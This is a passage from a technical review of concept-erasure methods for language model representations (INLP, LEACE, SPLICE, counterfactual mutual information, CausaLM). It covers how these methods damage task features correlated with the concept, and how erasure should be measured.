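They varied the correlation between task and concept, measured by κ, the share of examples in which the two labels agree. A κ of 0.5 means no correlation, and the 100 biographies have a κ of 0.8.

For each dataset, they trained a "clean" classifier on examples with a single value of the concept, such as sentence pairs without negation words or tweets by women. Because the concept never varied, learning it would not have helped the classifier. They then froze the classifier and ran INLP on its representations, using data in which the concept did vary. If INLP removed only the concept, the classifier's accuracy should not have changed.

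On Synthetic-Text, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%) at every κ, and it fell sooner when κ was higher. Except at κ = 0.5, accuracy also fell to chance on MultiNLI and ended below 60% on the two Twitter datasets. Retraining the classifier after each round of INLP made the drop smaller, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8.

For the three real datasets, the runs at κ = 0.5 largely address the concern that the classifiers weren't clean. Training on text without negation removes the incentive to use negation as a shortcut, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier ignores the word "never" when it appears. In the κ = 0.5 runs, however, INLP removed the same concept from the same classifier and accuracy did not collapse, so the correlation must be responsible for the collapse in the other runs.

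It is less certain how severe the effect is in general. On the real datasets, each probe was a linear layer trained for one pass over the data at a low learning rate. A probe trained so briefly is likely to rely on whatever information dominates the representation, which in a fine-tuned model is information about the task. Better-trained probes might have done less damage.

INLP's developers recommend stopping when main-task accuracy starts to drop, but this can leave the classifier more dependent on the concept than before. Kumar and colleagues tested their definition directly on Synthetic-Text by adding or removing the padding and measuring how much the classifier's predicted probability changed. At κ = 0.8, when accuracy first dropped, changing the padding shifted the prediction by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any erasure. INLP had mixed length into the features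 the classifier uses, as in the example of the nurses.

### Why a stalled probe is ambiguous

Kumar and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the adversarial objective, but none removed the concept completely. On MultiNLI, the final classifier still depended substantially on negation, though less than a normally trained one did. On the other datasets there was no significant improvement. When they started from a clean classifier, adversarial removal made it depend on the concept.

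The adversarial probe's accuracy on MultiNLI fell only to about κ, not to 50%. A successful method would produce this result, because the remaining task features predict the concept with accuracy κ, but so would some failures. In the example of the 100 biographies, a probe scores 80% if an eraser deletes gender and keeps profession. A probe also scores 80% if an eraser deletes profession and flips the gender coordinate of 20 people chosen at random, even though gender is then the only thing left.

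A score of 50% would not be reassuring either. An eraser can only reach it by damaging the profession feature, so on the causal view it is a sign of failure. No probe score on correlated data can therefore establish success. (In 2018 Elazar and Goldberg had judged adversarial removal a failure because probes could still predict the removed attribute, an inference that Kumar and colleagues dispute.)

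### The spuriousness score and the clean-classifier check

Kumar and colleagues propose to measure what the final classifier does instead. Call the examples that go against the correlation the minority group, S_min. In the biographies these are the women surgeons and men nurses. A classifier that uses gender as a shortcut for profession will do badly on them. The spuriousness score of a classifier f is

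ψ(f) = | 1 − Acc_f(S_min) / Acc*(S_min) |,

where Acc_f is its accuracy and Acc* is that of a clean classifier. If the clean classifier is right about 90% of the minority group and f about 63%, the score is 0.3.

An auditor needs task and concept labels for the same examples, enough minority examples, and a clean classifier to compare with. The score is defined for binary tasks and concepts. On Synthetic-Text, its correlation with the direct test of adding or removing padding was 0.83 in one setting and 0.95 in another, but judging by the reported p-values, each correlation was computed from only about six points.

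The score can also make general damage look like reliance on the concept, which matters for erasure. A classifier that guesses at random uses no concept, yet it classifies about 50% of the minority group correctly, which gives a score of 0.44 in the example above. Comparing accuracy on the minority group with accuracy on everyone else would reveal the difference, since random guessing is equally bad on both.

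Their other proposal is to apply the eraser to a clean classifier and check whether the classifier stays clean, the same sanity check already used on INLP. This requires concept labels and enough examples with a single concept value to train on. It detects only harm, so an eraser that does nothing passes.

### Erasers without a trained probe

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on probes will fail in similar ways. LEACE trains no probe, so it might avoid these failures.

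Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, repeated the clean-classifier check with LEACE included. They used MultiNLI, but their concept was a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence. Unlike a negation word, the marks hardly change what the sentence means. They trained BERT only on examples without the marks, fitted each eraser on data in which the marks correlated with contradiction, and tested on data without the correlation. Every eraser except their own lowered the clean model's accuracy, and the drop grew with the correlation.

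The biographies show why LEACE also causes this damage. In the original table, the average woman is at (1, 0.6), because most of the women are nurses, and the average man is at (−1, −0.6). Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal, so any linear edit that achieves it must delete the slanted direction (1, 0.6). The slant comes from the data, so a better probe would not remove it. Kumar and colleagues' diagnosis is therefore too narrow, because bad probes can add to the damage but some of it follows from the statistical definition itself.

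The reversal seen with the misclassified nurse also occurs with photographs of birds. Most landbirds in the training set appear on land and most waterbirds on water, and the erasers were meant to remove information about the background from the representations. After INLP, LEACE and a third linear method, classifiers did much worse on the common combinations, such as landbirds on land, than on the rare ones. In one image, the water behind a waterbird counted toward the landbird class in the edited model.

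JSE, an eraser by Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, estimates the concept and task directions together. It requires the two sets to be perpendicular, and it deletes a direction only if that direction predicts the concept better than it predicts the task. The method needs task labels, and the concept and task directions may not actually be perpendicular. JSE also does not guarantee linear guardedness, which is expected because it keeps features that correlate with the concept.

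Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, ask how much a linear eraser can preserve without giving up that guarantee. Linear erasers that delete the same directions can still differ in how they rearrange what is left. Holstege et al. use this freedom in their method, SPLICE (called SPLINCE in later papers), to preserve the covariance with a task label. But they also prove that if someone retrains a linear classifier on the result without penalizing large weights, all erasers that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions, and the task information in those directions is lost.

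The rearrangement does matter when the classifier is frozen or when retraining penalizes large weights. In one experiment, they removed stereotypes about professions from Llama language models while trying to keep factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, one unit of factual maleness originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0. This fell to 7.7 after LEACE and to 13.4 after SPLICE. Both nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes. In Llama 2 7B, however, SPLICE raised the multiplier for factual gender from 15.7 to 24.3. A method can evidently preserve a covariance and still change how the model uses a feature.

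### Who decides what the concept causes?

Applying the definition of a concept-causal feature requires knowing how the input would change if the concept changed. Nobody knows, for example, what a woman's tweet would have said if she had been a man, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such changes are impossible to know for most sensitive concepts. They knew the change only for Synthetic-Text, where they had added the padding themselves.

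Even where the change is easy to make, it may affect more than the concept. Adding "never" to "the children slept" often changes whether the sentence contradicts another one. The features that encode contradiction then change too, so the definition classes them as concept-causal and requires their removal, even though they are the task features that Kumar and colleagues want to protect. Their division of features into two separate blocks fits padding and exclamation marks much better than negation.

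Gender and profession raise the same problem. The profession coordinate is concept-causal if gender influences profession, but not if templates or a website's selection produced the correlation. If one instead stipulates that only the gender words in the text change, profession stays in all three graphs. The definition doesn't specify which reading to use, so two auditors can accept it and still disagree about whether an eraser should remove profession.

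Meeting this definition also does not stop an employer from using profession as a proxy for gender. For fair decisions, Kumar and colleagues suggest constraining the classifier's predictions instead of its representations, which they consider a better-defined task.

### The objection to amnesic probing

The causal-feature view is more persuasive when the aim is to understand a model. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) wanted to know which properties a model uses, and found that probe accuracy for a property did not correlate with the property's importance to BERT's task. They therefore used INLP to remove a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's representations and measured whether the model became worse at predicting words. If it did, they concluded that the model had been using the property.

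The clean classifiers are counterexamples to this inference. Although there was no reason for them to use the concept, INLP still reduced their accuracy to chance or close to it, because it removed correlated features that they did use. Someone applying amnesic probing would conclude that the MultiNLI classifier depended on negation, but the drop in performance shows only that it used something among the deleted directions. The same objection applies when Belrose and colleagues use LEACE to measure how much language models depend on part of speech, since LEACE also deletes correlated features.

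The objection is weaker if performance does not drop. If the model performs as well after an eraser removes the concept and some of its correlates, that is good evidence that it did not need the concept. But this holds only if the concept is gone, and the early-stopping results show that INLP can leave it in place, mixed into other features. Later research suggests that the problem mostly affects methods that remove a concept, and that methods that switch it to another value are more reliable.

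## Measuring concept information after the correlation has been broken

Kumar and colleagues' definition depends on how a text would read if the concept had been different, which is usually unknown. Guerner and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the representation instead of the text. They split a language model's vectors into a part for the concept and a remainder, combine the concept part from one text with the remainder from another, and observe which words the model then produces. They want a measure that ignores the concept's correlates without requiring rewritten texts or a probe.

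### Where ordinary information fails

In their toy example, the next word is "goes" in 70% of contexts and "walk" in the other 30%. Suppose each context's vector has a number coordinate (+1 for singular, −1 for plural) and a verb coordinate (+1 for *go*, −1 for *walk*). The "goes" contexts are then at (1, 1) and the "walk" contexts at (−1, −1). The uncertainty about number is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits.

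Deleting the number coordinate is the right edit, but all 0.88 bits of information about number remain because number can still be inferred from the verb. Deleting the verb coordinate instead leaves number untouched and also leaves 0.88 bits. Ordinary mutual information therefore gives both edits the same score, although only the first is right.

Guerner and colleagues say that reaching zero requires deleting the whole space. In fact, deleting only the slanted line through the two points is enough, but this also removes everything that distinguishes the verbs.

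### Combining parts of different texts

The split uses a matrix P that projects each vector h onto the remainder, h⊥ = Ph. The concept part is what P removes, h∥ = h − Ph, and for a concept with two values it has one dimension. The measurement then takes four steps:

1. Let the model generate text, and store the vector from which it predicts each word.
2. Draw two of these vectors independently, and add the concept part of one to the remainder of the other.
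3. Give the sum to the model, and record the probability of each possible next word.
4. Look up the concept value of each word in a list ("walks" is singular, "walk" is plural).

As a formula, the joint distribution of word x, concept value c and the two parts is

q(x, c, h∥, h⊥) = p(h∥) · p(h⊥) · p_LM(x | h∥ + h⊥) · ι(c | x),

where p_LM is the model's own prediction and ι(c | x) is 1 if word x has the value c and 0 otherwise. The product p(h∥) · p(h⊥) is where the correlation breaks, because in real text the two parts come from the same context. Counterfactual mutual information is ordinary mutual information computed under q:

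I_q(C; H⊥) = Σ q(c, h⊥) · log₂ [ q(c, h⊥) / ( q(c) q(h⊥) ) ].

In the toy example, independent draws produce "goes" 49% of the time, "go" 21%, "walks" 21% and "walk" 9%. The share of singulars is now 70% for both *go* (49 of 70) and *walk* (21 of 30), so the verb coordinate no longer predicts number. Under the new measure, deleting the number coordinate leaves 0 bits of information about number. If we had mistaken the verb coordinate for the concept part and deleted it instead, the remainder would still determine number, leaving 0.88 bits.

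Medical trials use the same idea when they assign a drug by coin toss. Outside the trial, sicker patients may be more likely to take the drug, but the coin toss removes that link, so any remaining difference between the groups is due to the drug. Guerner and colleagues accept that the two parts of a representation are probably never independent in practice, but they impose independence because they want a measure that gives the correct direction the best possible score.

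C is now the grammatical number of the word that the model produces, so a score of zero doesn't mean that nobody can recover the concept. After the number coordinate is removed, a probe can still identify the number of every original context from the verb coordinate, and a new layer trained on the edited vectors could learn to do the same. The measure is useful for studying what a given model does with its representations, but it doesn't show that the concept is hidden from someone else who obtains them.

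### Four requirements

Erasing everything would also reduce I_q(C; H⊥) to zero, so Guerner and colleagues add three more requirements. Two of them use conditional information, I_q(X; H | C), which measures how much information a vector gives about the next word X when the concept value is already known. Each quantity in the last column should be close to zero.

| Property | Requirement | Quantity |
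|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The remainder reveals nothing about the concept | I_q(C; H⊥) |
| Encapsulation | The concept part reveals as much about the concept as the whole vector | I_q(C; H) − I_q(C; H∥) |
| Containment | For a known concept value, the concept part reveals nothing about the word | I_q(X; H∥ \| C) |
| Stability | For a known concept value, the remainder reveals as much about the word as the whole vector | I_q(X; H \| C) − I_q(X; H⊥ \| C) |

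In the toy example, all four quantities are exactly 0 when the concept part is the number coordinate and 0.88 when it is the verb coordinate.

But the slanted line through the two points also scores 0 on all four. The two kinds of context differ only along this line, so they have the same remainder, and recombining them gives back the original two points with the correlation intact. Containment does not detect the problem, because once we know the word is singular, it can only be "goes", and there is nothing more to reveal about it.

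If each verb occurred at least sometimes in each number, the slanted line would get a less than perfect containment score, because position along it would help predict the verb even when the number is known. So the correct direction always gets a perfect score in such examples, but a perfect score identifies it only if the data include cases that break the usual pairing of the concept with its correlate. Natural text usually contains such cases for verbs and number, but they may be rare for other concepts.

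### The causal graph and Theorem 4.1

Guerner and colleagues justify the independent draws with a causal graph of how a language model writes. The preceding text influences the number of the next word but does not fully determine it. The number then determines the concept part of the vector, the text determines the remainder, and both parts together determine the word:

text → number → h∥ → word, and text → h⊥ → word.

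In an ordinary language model, however, the text alone determines the whole vector, with no separate random choice of number before the choice of word. Guerner and colleagues acknowledge this difference and consider it minor.

The intervention do(C=c) sets the number from outside and so removes the arrow from text to number. For a given remainder, the next word then has the distribution

p(x | h⊥, do(C=c)) = Σ_g p_LM(x | h⊥ + (g − Pg)) · p(g | c),

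where g runs over vectors from contexts in which the number is c. To make the verb after "The kids" singular, one keeps the remainder of the vector for "The kids", adds the concept part from a singular context, and averages the model's predictions over many such contexts.

Theorem 4.1 states that under this intervention P meets all four requirements exactly. Erasure holds because the intervention sets the number without regard to the text, which makes the number independent of the remainder. This would be true even if the intervention had no effect on the model's output, because C in the theorem is the number that was set, while C in the measurements is the number of the word the model produced. The two agree only if the model produces a word with the number that was set. The proof of containment also assumes that the number alone determines the concept part, so that every singular context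 has exactly the same concept part.

The theorem shows that the four requirements are consistent with the graph. It does not show that any real model works like the graph, or that a direction with good scores must be the causal one. The slanted line has good scores but is not the causal direction.

The word "counterfactual" also overstates what the method does. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) points out that editing a model's representations cannot answer counterfactual questions, such as what a particular string would have been if the same model had written it after the edit. I_q is at the interventional level of Pearl's hierarchy, because it averages over many contexts and does not hold fixed what happened in any one of them.

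### What LEACE's direction contains

In principle, one could search for the P with the best scores, but Guerner and colleagues did not, because the computation involves nested sums over every vector the model could produce. They took the direction that LEACE finds from ordinary correlations and used their own measure only to evaluate it.

They tested grammatical number in English verbs with GPT-2 and Llama 2, and grammatical gender in French adjectives with a French version of GPT-2. They also used restaurant reviews from the CEBaB benchmark, with four concepts that can be positive or negative: ambiance, food, noise and service. To make the next word express a concept, they ended each review with a prompt such as "The food was" and checked whether the model continued with a positive or negative adjective.

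Each result is relative to the ordinary information in the unedited vectors, and the ideal value is 1. For example, the erasure ratio is 1 − I_q(C; H⊥) / I(C; H). "Ordinary erasure" in the table is the same ratio calculated without recombination.

| Concept and model | Ordinary erasure | Counterfactual erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
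| Number, Llama 2 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Gender, French GPT-2 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Ambiance, GPT-2 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Food, GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Noise, GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Service, GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Across all concepts and models, counterfactual erasure averaged 0.64 and encapsulation averaged 0.50. So a single direction out of many hundreds holds about half of what the model uses to choose the concept value, but deleting it leaves about a third of the concept information behind.

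The two erasure ratios differ most for food. The edit removed only 27% of the information about whether the food was good by the ordinary measure, but 74% by the counterfactual measure. Someone who liked the service probably liked the food too, so the rest of the vector can predict the verdict on the food even if the model doesn't use that part to determine it. Guerner and colleagues conclude that LEACE found the concept's direction more accurately than the ordinary measure suggests.

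A less favourable explanation is that recombination disrupts the model, so that its output depends less on either part. The erasure ratio would then rise for the wrong reason, which makes it hard to interpret without the encapsulation ratio. This may have happened with ambiance, where erasure is a good 0.84 but encapsulation is only 0.09. The two parts together account for just 25% of the original information, so either they have their effect mainly in combination or the recombined vectors no longer produce a clear output. For food, the two parts add up to 85%, so disruption explains much less of that result. For one restaurant concept in Llama 2, the sum reached 1.21. It can exceed 1 because the numerator comes from recombined vectors and the denominator from natural ones, and this is another sign that the model can behave differently on the two.

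Even for number, the simplest concept, the direction is far from ideal. Correlates of number may have skewed the direction LEACE found, or the model may not encode number along a straight line, and Guerner and colleagues cannot tell which. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, provide evidence for a third possible reason, which is that LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it. When they fitted LEACE to recordings of 40 speakers, a speech model's representations still contained a good deal of information about the identity of 40 other speakers. This leakage disappeared when they fitted and tested LEACE on the same speakers.

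### Turning singular into plural

A direction that really carries a concept should also let us control that concept. Guerner and colleagues took sentences with a known correct verb, applied do(C=singular) or do(C=plural), and checked whether the model then preferred the requested form, such as "walks" over "walk". In both English models, the intervention worked nearly as often as the unedited model chose the correct form. It failed in French, where the model preferred the requested gender less often than it chose the correct gender after plain erasure.

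They attribute the worse result to the French model, which is smaller than the English ones and was trained on less data. They had found that small English GPT-2 models also did worse on number. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changes the language, the concept and the model at once, so it cannot show which was responsible.

The success with number is weaker evidence for the direction than it may seem, because the test compares two forms of the same verb and can't detect whether the verb itself also changed. Suppose we used the slanted line from the toy example to make a "walk" context singular. The vector would move from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), where "goes" scores highest. If the model scores each word by how well its position matches the vector, "walks" (at 1, −1) also scores higher than "walk" there, so the edit passes the test. Guerner and colleagues conclude that controlling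 a concept doesn't require finding its exact causal direction, as long as the direction used holds a large share of the information.

### Vectors that no text produces

In the toy example, the model was never given "go" or "walks", yet the measure depends on how it responds to vectors that stand for them. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is normal. Suppose the natural vectors fill a disc. Combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point outside the disc, 1.41 times the radius from the centre. They prove that some recombination falls outside every shape except a box whose sides line up with the split between the parts, where the parts can already vary freely. When a concept is correlated with the remainder, which is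 when the measure is needed, some recombinations are at least very unusual.

Moving a vector outside the natural region is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which it does. One unit adds a vector's first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and outputs zero unless the result is positive. The result is 0 for natural vectors of class A and −1 or −2 for those of class B, so the unit always outputs zero on natural vectors. They then added the average difference between the classes to a class B vector, which is a common way of switching a concept. The unit's result rose to 0.5, and the network classified the vector as A only because of this unit. The intervention had the expected effect, but through a mechanism that the network never uses on real inputs.

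Guerner and colleagues' experiments are less exposed to this danger than most because they edit the model's last hidden state. The output layer computes the word probabilities directly from that state, so there are no later hidden layers in which the edit could activate a silent unit. But their results concern only the last stage of the computation, and the danger still fully applies to studies of how a model handles grammatical number in its middle layers.

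Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how large this problem is for verb number and for the choice between "he" and "she". They planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they would know which interventions succeeded through them. These pathways were inactive on all the test sentences. On the pronoun task, discarding vectors that lie far from any natural one would not reliably remove the successes that relied on a planted pathway, because two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying them.

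Results are better for unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. But when Liu and Chen searched Qwen2.5-7B for directions away from the genuine one, about 30% of the successful interventions on verb number relied on such neurons. Their detector also becomes unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual, and recombining two natural parts is likely to produce such combinations.

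### Finding independent parts instead of imposing independence

One way to avoid unnatural vectors is to look for parts of the representation that already vary independently. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) rotated a model's representation space and divided it into subspaces so that every vector has a close neighbour within each subspace. This tends to make the subspaces less dependent on each other. In GPT-2, they swapped one subspace at a time between inputs and measured how strongly the effect was concentrated in a few subspaces. On a scale from 0 (evenly spread) towards 1 (all in one subspace), their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random division.

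Huang and Hahn's procedure solves a different problem from concept erasure, because it merges subspaces that remain strongly dependent. In the toy example, it would put number and verb in the same subspace, and it might do the same with gender and profession if they were correlated strongly enough. Recombination can separate such pairs because it does not require them to be independent in the data.

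Guerner and colleagues also assume that each concept has its own linear subspace. Without this assumption, a different problem arises. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that sufficiently flexible nonlinear maps can match almost any network to any causal description, in which case we learn little about the network from a successful match. Even a linear subspace may not be unique, because a model can store a concept twice, leaving no single "concept part". Naowarat and colleagues found that LEACE and logistic regression identified different directions for gender in BERT. Each direction alone predicted gender as well as the full representation did, but a probe could still recover much of the gender information from what remained after the regression's direction was deleted.

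### Training on swaps

No published method seems to optimize counterfactual information directly, but several methods approximate its sums with samples. Naowarat and colleagues train probes to predict the target concept and another concept from each of the concept part and the remainder, which gives four scores that roughly correspond to the four requirements. This takes little compute and works for models that do not generate text. However, the probes use natural vectors in which the correlation is intact, so a correlated concept in the remainder again counts as leakage.

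In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) come closer to this measurement. They give a model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace one part of its representation of Paris with the same part for Tokyo. If this part encodes the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". If it encodes nothing else, the same swap should leave "French" as the answer to a prompt about the language. Cause is the rate at which the target answer changes as expected, Isolate is the rate at which the other answers stay the same, and the overall score is their average. When the pairs of inputs are random, each swap is a draw from Guerner and colleagues' recombined distribution. Cause then corresponds roughly to encapsulation, while Isolate measures whether the part encodes nothing else.

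Because both rates depend on individual predictions, Huang and colleagues could train a subspace on them directly. In Llama 2 7B, this method scored 60.1% on entities it had not seen in training and 65.6% on new prompts. A direction from linear adversarial erasure, which uses correlations, scored 48.8% and 50.9% on the same tests, and swapping the whole vector scored about 40%. Training on interventions finds better directions than training on correlations, at least by this standard. However, it requires a known correct answer for every swap. These answers are available for cities and continents but would be hard to supply for the tone of a restaurant review.

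Some attributes remained entangled under every method. Language could be separated from continent, but changing a city's country also changed its language, even when the training penalized this. Guerner and colleagues' framework would treat language as a correlate that an eraser of "country" should leave unchanged. But if the model derives a city's language from its country, no edit to the country can leave the language unchanged, and the change in language is an effect of the country concept.

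## The paired-input view: the representation must not change when the concept does

In the paired-input view, a concept has been removed if a case has the same representation under two different values of the concept. Before testing this, someone has to decide what else should change along with the concept. For example, if an edit that moves Paris to another country also changes the language spoken there, they have to decide whether the change in language is damage or part of changing the country.

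*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* states the condition for a predictor f:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

where X(z) is the input as it would have been had the concept had the value z. The equality must hold for every case, apart from a set of cases with probability zero. The paper calls this counterfactual invariance and uses it to make sense of stress tests, in which someone changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and checks that the predicted sentiment stays the same. If the concept is sex or race and f makes decisions about people, the condition is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

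The best argument for this view is that when f is an eraser, the condition covers every later use of the representation, because any classifier that sees only f(X) must give both versions the same answer. A company that shares such representations can promise each applicant that any classifier a customer trains on them would have given the same result if the applicant had been of the other gender. With zero leakage alone, the company can only make a promise about women and men as groups.

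The condition is also less destructive than removing every concept-causal feature. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example that translates easily to gender. Suppose a feature is 0 or 1 for men and 2 or 3 for women, and an unrelated coin toss decides whether it is odd or even. The feature changes with gender, so the causal-feature view requires an eraser to remove it, while the paired-input view lets the eraser keep whether the number is odd. But the condition doesn't require an eraser to keep anything, so one that maps every input to the same point also passes.

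### Which independence to test

Nobody observes both X(z) and X(z′) for a real person, so an auditor can't check the condition directly on ordinary data. But the condition implies that f(X) is independent of the concept, either overall or among cases with the same label, and the auditor can test this independence. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* proves that the causal graph determines which of the two independences follows.

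If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes a review to explain a star rating, an invariant f(X) must be independent of the concept among cases with the same label. In other cases the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful. If the concept and the label also share a common cause, f(X) must be independent of the concept overall.

Fawkes and Evans give a more general rule. An invariant f(X) is independent of the concept once we hold fixed any set of variables that accounts for all the non-causal association between the two. For the constructed biographies, this gives:

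| Source of the correlation | What an invariant representation must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Gender influences profession | No information about gender overall |
| Templates influence both | No information about gender within each profession |
| The website selects on both | No information about gender within each profession |

Deleting the gender coordinate leaves 0.28 bits of information about gender overall but none within a profession. It therefore passes the within-profession test, which is the right one for the second and third graphs, but fails the overall test, which is the right one for the first. An eraser can pass both tests only if it also damages information about profession, so an auditor who assumes the wrong graph may reject a good eraser or demand a worse one.

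The choice of penalty also matters in practice. In one experiment, *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* trained BERT to predict the scores of clothing reviews in which a random variable determined whether common words such as "the" appeared as "thexxxxx". Training penalized one of the two kinds of dependence. The score causes the text here, so the penalty should apply within each score. With that penalty, switching the spellings changed 1.4% of predictions, compared with 2.8% at best with the other penalty. In another experiment, BERT predicted whether a product was clothing, and the test swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. Training with the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to these swaps than training with no penalty.

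### How far independence is from invariance

Invariance requires passing the right independence test, but passing does not guarantee invariance, because the test compares distributions rather than individual pairs. The test can also fail to detect an effect of the concept if a common cause left out of the graph happens to offset it.

Fawkes and Evans show how large the gap can be. Suppose the edited representation is a single bit, and let p be the share of women for whom it is 0. If the bit is independent of gender, p is also the share of men. The share of people whose bit would stay the same if their gender changed is then

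1 − 2p + 2λ,

where λ can be anything from max(0, 2p − 1) to p. The data determine p but not λ. When p is 0.5, the share can be anything from 0 to 100%, so a bit that carries no information about gender might still change for every single person. They prove that no set of independences guarantees a minimum level of agreement. Among discrete models that satisfy the independences, those that are exactly invariant make up a vanishing fraction.

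The perfect erasure function discussed earlier shows the same thing for the biographies. It sends women nurses and men surgeons to one point, and women surgeons and men nurses to another, which leaves zero bits about gender. But the number of people who would stay at the same point depends on what they would have become:

| What would happen if a person's gender changed | People who stay at the same point |
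|---|---|
| Everyone would have the other profession (population B) | 100% |
| 60% would have the other profession (population A) | 60% |
| Nobody's profession would change (templates or website) | 0% |

Still, these results concern what is possible, not what training usually produces. In the experiment with altered spellings, the penalty brought the model close to invariance. Ignoring "thexxxxx" is probably easier for a network than using it in a way that cancels out exactly.

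Population A also shows that the condition can remove all information about profession. Some of its members would be nurses as women and surgeons as men, so women nurses and men surgeons must share a point. Others would be nurses either way, so women nurses and men nurses must share a point. Others would be surgeons either way, so women surgeons and men surgeons must as well. All four groups therefore end up at a single point. According to Fawkes and Evans, an invariant function in almost all discrete causal models can use only variables that the concept does not influence, so if the concept influences all of them, only constant functions are invariant. Population B is an exception only because none of its members would have the same profession either way.

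### What stays fixed in a pair

How much an eraser must destroy therefore depends on what changes along with the concept. Swapping "she" for "he" in a biography produces a different pair than imagining the woman as a man does, because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues noted of their biographies, the man might have had another job and other hobbies.

To make the difference precise, let x(g, p) be the biography of a person with gender g and profession p, and let P(g) be the profession that this person would have had as gender g. Changing only the words for gender gives the pair

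x(woman, p) and x(man, p),

while changing gender and letting profession follow gives

x(woman, P(woman)) and x(man, P(man)).

Deleting the gender coordinate makes every pair of the first kind identical. Pairs of the second kind still differ if the person would have had a different profession. Whether anyone can meaningfully change a person's gender or race in this way is disputed. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, call biographies with swapped gender words flawed counterfactuals because other factors correlated with gender stay the same. This is a flaw only if the counterfactual is meant to change those factors along with gender.

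Even a paper that defines its input pairs carefully can test on pairs of a different kind. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, X(z) includes every effect of the concept on the text. The paper's example is an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer and therefore more helpful review. Changing the sentiment would also change the length, so an invariant predictor of helpfulness can't use length, even though length would be useful. But the paper's stress tests swap only the adjectives, which leaves the length almost unchanged. A predictor that relied on length would violate the definition and still pass these tests.

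It is sometimes hard to imagine a pair of inputs that differ only in the concept. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) describes a clinical note in which a patient's depression leads the doctor to recommend a treatment, and the recommendation shapes the text. If depression is the only reason for the recommendation, no sensible note describes the same recommendation for a patient without depression. If there are several reasons, one can change the depression, but the recommendation changes with it. An eraser therefore can't remove depression while preserving everything about the recommendation.

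### CausaLM: forgetting one concept and protecting another

Feder and colleagues want to measure how much a concept affects a text classifier. They look for a representation that is the same for two texts that differ only in that concept, and that still encodes all other concepts as before. The user first draws a causal graph, then picks a treated concept to remove and a control concept to protect. The control should correlate with the treated concept but not be caused by it. For example, if the treated concept is the use of adjectives, the control could be the politician an article discusses.

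They then continue BERT's original training with two extra tasks and minimize

L = L_words + L_sentences + L_control − λ · L_treated.

The first two terms are BERT's usual losses for predicting hidden words and for judging whether one sentence follows another. L_control is the loss of a classifier that predicts the control concept, so BERT has to keep that information. L_treated is the loss of a classifier that predicts the treated concept. The minus sign before it makes this a form of adversarial removal, and λ sets the strength of the removal. This training happens before anyone trains a classifier for the main task, so BERT is not directly balancing forgetting the concept against doing that task well.

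To test the method, Feder and colleagues generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates, each about a person in a certain mood, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym". They copied each sentence twice, once with a name and pronouns of the other gender and once with a name associated with another race. In these data, gender influences only names and pronouns, so the two kinds of pair are the same. The true effect in the table below is the change in the classifier's mood probabilities between a sentence and its copy, summed over the moods and averaged over sentences. The CausaLM estimate compares a classifier on ordinary BERT with one on the retrained BERT, and the last column gives the estimate when INLP is used to erase the concept instead.

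| Concept and data | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, unrelated to mood | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender, correlated with mood | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race, unrelated to mood | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race, correlated with mood | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimate is much closer to the true effect than INLP's in every row. Comparing the average predictions for women and men in the second row would have given 0.057, far below the true effect. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP overestimates because it doesn't protect control concepts. But INLP's estimate for race was 0.591 even where race was unrelated to mood, so much of the error more likely comes from broader damage to the representation.

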